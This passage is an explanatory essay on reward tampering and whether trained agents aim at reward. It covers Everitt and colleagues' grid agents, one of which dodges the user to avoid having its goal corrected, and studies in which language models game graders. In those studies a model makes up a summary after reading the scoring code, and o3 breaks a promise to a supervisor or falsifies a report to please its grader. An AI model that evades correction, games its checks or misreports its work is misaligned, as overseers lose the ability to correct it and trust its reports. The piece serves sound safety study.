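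Schulz and Scheuber proposed the devaluation experiment but did not run it, and no one else appears to have published a devaluation test on a language model. The kind of training it needs is also rare in related research. Of the 43 studies of psychiatric or similar states in machines that they audited, only two produced such a state in a language model purely through the consequences of the model's actions.

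An experimenter could adapt the two-lever control from animal research by training an agent to use two software tools that earn different kinds of token, both with invented names. If one kind of token then became worthless, an agent that knew what each tool earned and acted on that knowledge would give up only the tool that earned that kind.

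## When a planner's goal becomes the reward signal itself

A planner's choices depend on how it scores possible futures. One planner might score them by the food it expects, and another by the reward signal it expects. Both stop pressing a lever once its pellets become sickening, but only the second seeks out a wire that delivers the signal without any food.

In 1954, Olds and Milner connected a bar to the reward centre of rats' brains, so that each push sent a current. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) compares this with a theoretical result by Ring and Orseau, who showed that reinforcement learning agents would choose to use a "delusion box" that could increase the reward they observe. The rats' repeated pushing isn't evidence of planning, since a model-free learner that pushed the bar by chance would also push it again. A planner could go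 to the bar without having tried it.

### Two ways to score a future

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) define reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. An agent can tamper with the reward function, for example by rewriting the program that computes it. It can also give the unchanged program false information, as the robot does when it covers its dirt sensor. Similarly, a self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

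Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from exploiting a badly written reward function that gives too much reward for the wrong result. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) instead uses "reward hacking" for both and reserves "wireheading" for interference with the measurement. A tampering plan produces the reward the planner predicts, unlike a plan that exploits errors in the world model.

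Whether a planner has a reason to tamper depends on how it scores the future. Suppose it is choosing at time k. Sₜ is the state at a later time t, and Θₜ stands for the settings of the reward function at that time. Everitt and colleagues compare two sums over all the later steps:

- Standard agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)
- Current-reward-function agent: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The standard agent adds up the rewards it will actually observe, so it gains if it can make the future settings more generous. The current-reward-function agent scores every future state by the settings it has now, so more generous settings later would add nothing to its score, and it can't change the present ones in time to affect the choice. Everitt and colleagues trace this design to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for programs that could rewrite any part of their own code.

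### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues show what these agents would do on a small grid, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it observes this reward:

reward = diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area + rock setting × rocks in the goal area

Each setting is either +1 or −1. People want only diamonds, so the diamond setting should be +1 and the rock setting −1, but they start reversed. Each setting has a tile on the grid that flips it when the agent stands there. Another tile represents the user, who corrects both settings if the agent steps on it. This tile is in the agent's way, so the agent has to walk around it to avoid correction.

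Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. The table shows the results for the standard agent, two kinds of current-reward-function agent and an agent that tries to learn the intended reward:

| Agent | Final diamond and rock settings | In the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Diamond and both rocks | 3 | −1 |
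| Foresees changes to its goal | −1, +1 | Both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Ignores changes to its goal | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Learns the intended reward | +1, −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |

The standard agent avoids the user and flips the diamond setting, so that everything it collects earns a reward.

The agent that foresees changes to its goal judges each plan by the initial, mistaken settings. Stepping on the user's tile would lead it to collect the diamond instead of the rocks, which is worth −1 under those settings. It walks around the user instead and collects both rocks, for a score of 2. It also leaves the diamond setting alone, because flipping it would lead the agent to collect the diamond as well, lowering the score to 1. The agent therefore doesn't tamper with its settings to get a bigger signal, but it avoids having its wrong goal corrected.

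The agent that ignores such changes plans as though it will always pursue its present goal. It expects to collect both rocks whether or not it meets the user, so it has no reason to go around the tile. It walks straight across, the user corrects the settings, and at the next step it plans with the corrected settings and goes for the diamond.

This agent accepts correction because it makes a false prediction about its own future. It also has no reason to seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would just collect the rocks. Everitt and colleagues add that it won't protect its reward function from accidental changes, so the better design depends on whether accidents or uncorrected mistakes are the greater danger.

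The last agent treats the intended reward function, Θ*, as a fact it doesn't yet know. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

P(Θ* | data) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(data | Θ*, actions)

Suppose the planner thinks that people are equally likely to want only diamonds or only rocks. An object of either kind is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If the planner trusts the user, it expects to learn which kind to collect and then earn 1 per step from the diamond or 2 per step from the rocks. That averages 1.5 per step, so it visits the user first.

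The agent can see the value of asking only if its predictions include what it will learn. Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers could easily have it plan with its current best guess instead. It would then behave like the agent that ignores changes to its goal, with no reason to look for the user.

### What the results assume

Everitt and colleagues derived these results from diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. If no chain of arrows leads from an action through the reward function to the agent's score, the agent can't raise its score by changing the reward function. The results depend on leaving out certain arrows:

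| Agent | What the absence of arrows establishes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees changes | Its only possible reason to influence the reward function is to preserve it | Private, uninformative and state-based |
| Ignores changes | It has no reason to influence the reward function | Private and state-based |
| Learns the intended reward | Its only possible reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative | The same three conditions, applied to the data |

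A reward function is *private* if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the reward function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. A reward function is *uninformative* if it reveals nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction. It is *state-based* if the reward it assigns to a future state doesn't depend on what the reward settings will be by then.

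An agent that learns the intended reward might still interrogate the user forcefully to get better data. Its designers also have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn this relationship. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. Alternatively, the agent could predict which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then pursue that reward function.

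A current-reward-function agent can still tamper with the information its reward function receives. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. A reward function that counts diamonds in the image will count the fakes, so the agent will score that future highly even though its reward function never changes.

Hibbard's remedy is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that remembers taping a picture to its camera still believes the goal area is empty. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and their format can change as the agent learns. The simulated space robots that adapted to damage probably had this problem.

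### Whether trained agents aim at reward

The agents on the grid maximise a formula their designers wrote. Training a neural network with rewards doesn't give it such a formula, so researchers disagree about what the network will aim at.

Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that an agent trained with rewards will generally not make reward its main goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has never reinforced a decision made to get the button pressed.

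Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in training is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet most people mainly want other things.

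Turner also expects an intelligent robot that cares about rubbish to leave the button alone. It would foresee that pressing the button would make it care more about buttons and so put less rubbish in the bin. The agent that walked around the user to protect its interest in rocks used the same reasoning. If Turner is right, this reasoning would discourage an agent from seeking the reward signal, but it could also make the agent resist having a mistaken goal corrected.

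In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Turner also grants that AIXI, a theoretical planner designed to maximise the reward it observes, would take control of its reward signal.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, by Steven Byrnes, considers agents that learn a world model and plan with it. These agents also learn to predict immediate rewards and longer-term value, and they choose the plans they value most. Their values attach to concepts in the world model. When a reward is larger than expected, the learning process raises the value of whatever the agent was thinking about, which might be food, a friend or the reward signal itself. Byrnes therefore expects such an agent to want many things, possibly including the signal, but not usually the signal alone.

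The order of learning affects whether the agent comes to value the signal itself. Suppose its value function gives one weight to food and another to the signal. Both weights start at 0, and food always brings a reward of 1. If the agent thinks about both from the beginning, each prediction error raises both weights equally until they reach 0.5. The agent would then work as hard for the signal alone as for food alone. If it learns about food before it has any concept of the signal, food's weight reaches 1. Further meals produce no prediction error, so the signal's weight stays at 0.

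In the second case, the agent has no interest in a wire at first. Suppose it then touches the wire by accident and receives a reward of 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the signal's weight rises to 0.5 after the first touch, 0.95 after the second and 1.36 after the third. The agent now values the wire more than food. Anyone relying on Byrnes's argument would therefore need to keep the agent from trying the wire.

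An agent can also value something that triggers the reward signal. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines connecting a planner's reward function to a button on the wall. After a few presses, the planner will generally want people to press the button, much as a person can come to want an addictive drug. It might try to seize the button, but it needn't want to break open the wall and connect the wires behind it, because it values the button press rather than the signal.

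### The case that capable learners will aim at reward

In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano expects training to favour agents that aim at reward once they understand the world well enough, because an agent that chooses whatever it expects to earn the most reward will tend to earn more than one that just tries to complete the task. Lukas Finnveden adds that the two goals don't have to differ much for this to happen. If people rate an AI's answers, the AI can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer they will rate highest. Byrnes replies that a small advantage may not be decisive, since other features of training can favour an agent that earns slightly less reward.

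The policy-gradient rule from the junction example can show how fast such an advantage might grow. Suppose a network either thinks about the task, which earns 0.95 on average, or thinks about its grader, which earns 0.97. A *grader* is the process that scores its answers in training. If p is the probability of thinking about the grader, the preference for doing so grows relative to the alternative by this average amount per trial:

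2 × α × p × (1 − p) × (0.97 − 0.95)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a network that starts by thinking about its grader once in 100 trials would need about 27,000 trials to do so half the time. If it started at once in a million, it would need about 250 million. Real networks are far more complicated, but the calculation supports Christiano's claim that training favours thoughts about the grader, and Turner's claim that training can reinforce those thoughts only when they occur. *Physics of RL* likewise treats reward-seeking as a way of thinking that training always favours, and asks which starting models and training methods produce it.

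The two sides also disagree about whether an agent that understands its own training would seek reward. Jacob Cannell argues that an agent able to predict how a reward would change it can also predict the reward, and will therefore pursue it. Turner replies that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuits, and that an agent could likewise avoid rewards that would change it.

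Cannell's conclusion follows if the agent's value function scores plans by predicted reward. If it scores them by whether rubbish ends up in the bin, the same prediction gives the agent a reason to stay away. A better world model doesn't determine which of these the value function uses.

Confusing the reward function with the reward signal makes the dispute harder to follow. In a discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a later essay by Turner, one commenter points out that programs that search through possible moves maximise reward directly. A Go program does this in the sense that it searches for positions its reward function counts as wins. But its world model contains only the board, so it cannot plan to change the score inside the computer. It could aim at the signal only if its model included the machinery that produces it.

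An agent whose model includes its training may also seek reward as a means to another goal. If it expects low scores to lead to changes in its goals, it can protect those goals by scoring well. The agent that gathered rocks had no such reason to please the user, because it could protect its goal by avoiding the user. An agent that can't avoid its grader might pursue high reward even though its value function assigns value to something entirely different.

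### Language models and their graders

A language model learns about tests, graders and reinforcement learning from text before it receives any rewards. Turner's essay left this case open. In 2025, Turner acknowledged that such a model could have thoughts about reward early in training, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them.

Reward training makes language models more likely to exploit the way people evaluate their work. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by giving the rating link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read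 the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and then made up a summary.

They also compared four pairs of models, each with an earlier version and one that developers had trained further to reason, using reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later version exploited the evaluation more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Coding was a large part of the training, so the models might have learned to exploit evaluations while training on coding tasks and carried the behaviour over.

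These results don't show that the models aimed at a high score. Some earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Later versions talked more about scoring well without doing the task, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that the earlier ones might have had similar thoughts without expressing them. A model that makes up a missing summary could just be filling in every field, as it learned to do in training.

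Models can also learn to tamper with their reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with built-in loopholes, one of which involves reward tampering. Language models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This is compatible with Turner's account, because a model that happens to tamper and gets more reward will tend to tamper again, whether or not reward is its goal.

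A better test changes what a model believes its grader rewards and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents might say that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the other copy's would say the reverse. The documents described only what each party preferred, not how any model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

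They needed the opposing preferences because of a problem in their early experiments. If a model learned only that the grader liked a certain style, it might infer that users liked it too and adopt it for their sake. With the preferences in conflict, the researchers could measure the grader's influence as the difference between the copies:

influence = rate of a style when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the alternative

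The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions more often followed the grader over users, the company's leadership and an invented European law. The change was much smaller when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed in the other two.

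They then replaced coding style with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task; leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
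| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one transcript that the researchers selected, it recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as failures, but it predicted that the grader would run tests on the code and decided to break its promise. The early and late versions differed similarly in a second task, where the model could falsify a report.

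The models adjusted to new information without retraining on the task, so the experiment resembles the tests of outcome sensitivity in animals. It is closer to contingency degradation than to devaluation, because the documents changed which action would earn the grader's approval, not what that approval was worth. In the right-hand column, the late version usually left the task unfinished when it believed the grader would approve. Turner defines a reward optimiser by a similar choice. However, the researchers suspect that the documents also made honesty more prominent in general, because both sets made the early version break its promise much less often.

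Højmark and colleagues also tested a model that another research group had trained on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. On short programming problems, the grader's average influence on one feature of coding style was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the one that had learned to cheat. A second pair of models showed a smaller increase, from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so these models seem to have learned a more general tendency to satisfy graders.

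Højmark and colleagues cite tests in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of its grader. This changed what the model did and lowered its training reward, which supports the idea that representing the grader affects behaviour.

A fixed habit of cheating does not easily explain these findings, but the models' aims remain uncertain. The o3 results come from a single training run, and training on the documents might have changed more than the intended beliefs. The tests also measured how the models responded to a grader's imagined approval, rather than to the number that changes their weights. A model could care about approval, as Byrnes's planner cares about the button, without wanting to control that number.

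The experiments also don't show whether a model values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect another goal. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* answers "we can't tell what it is" to a common reaction to o3's reasoning, that the model was just seeking reward on each task and was therefore less worrying. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Once a model believes that nobody is grading it, it has nothing to aim at if it values approval for its own sake, but it could start to pursue another goal if it was protecting one.
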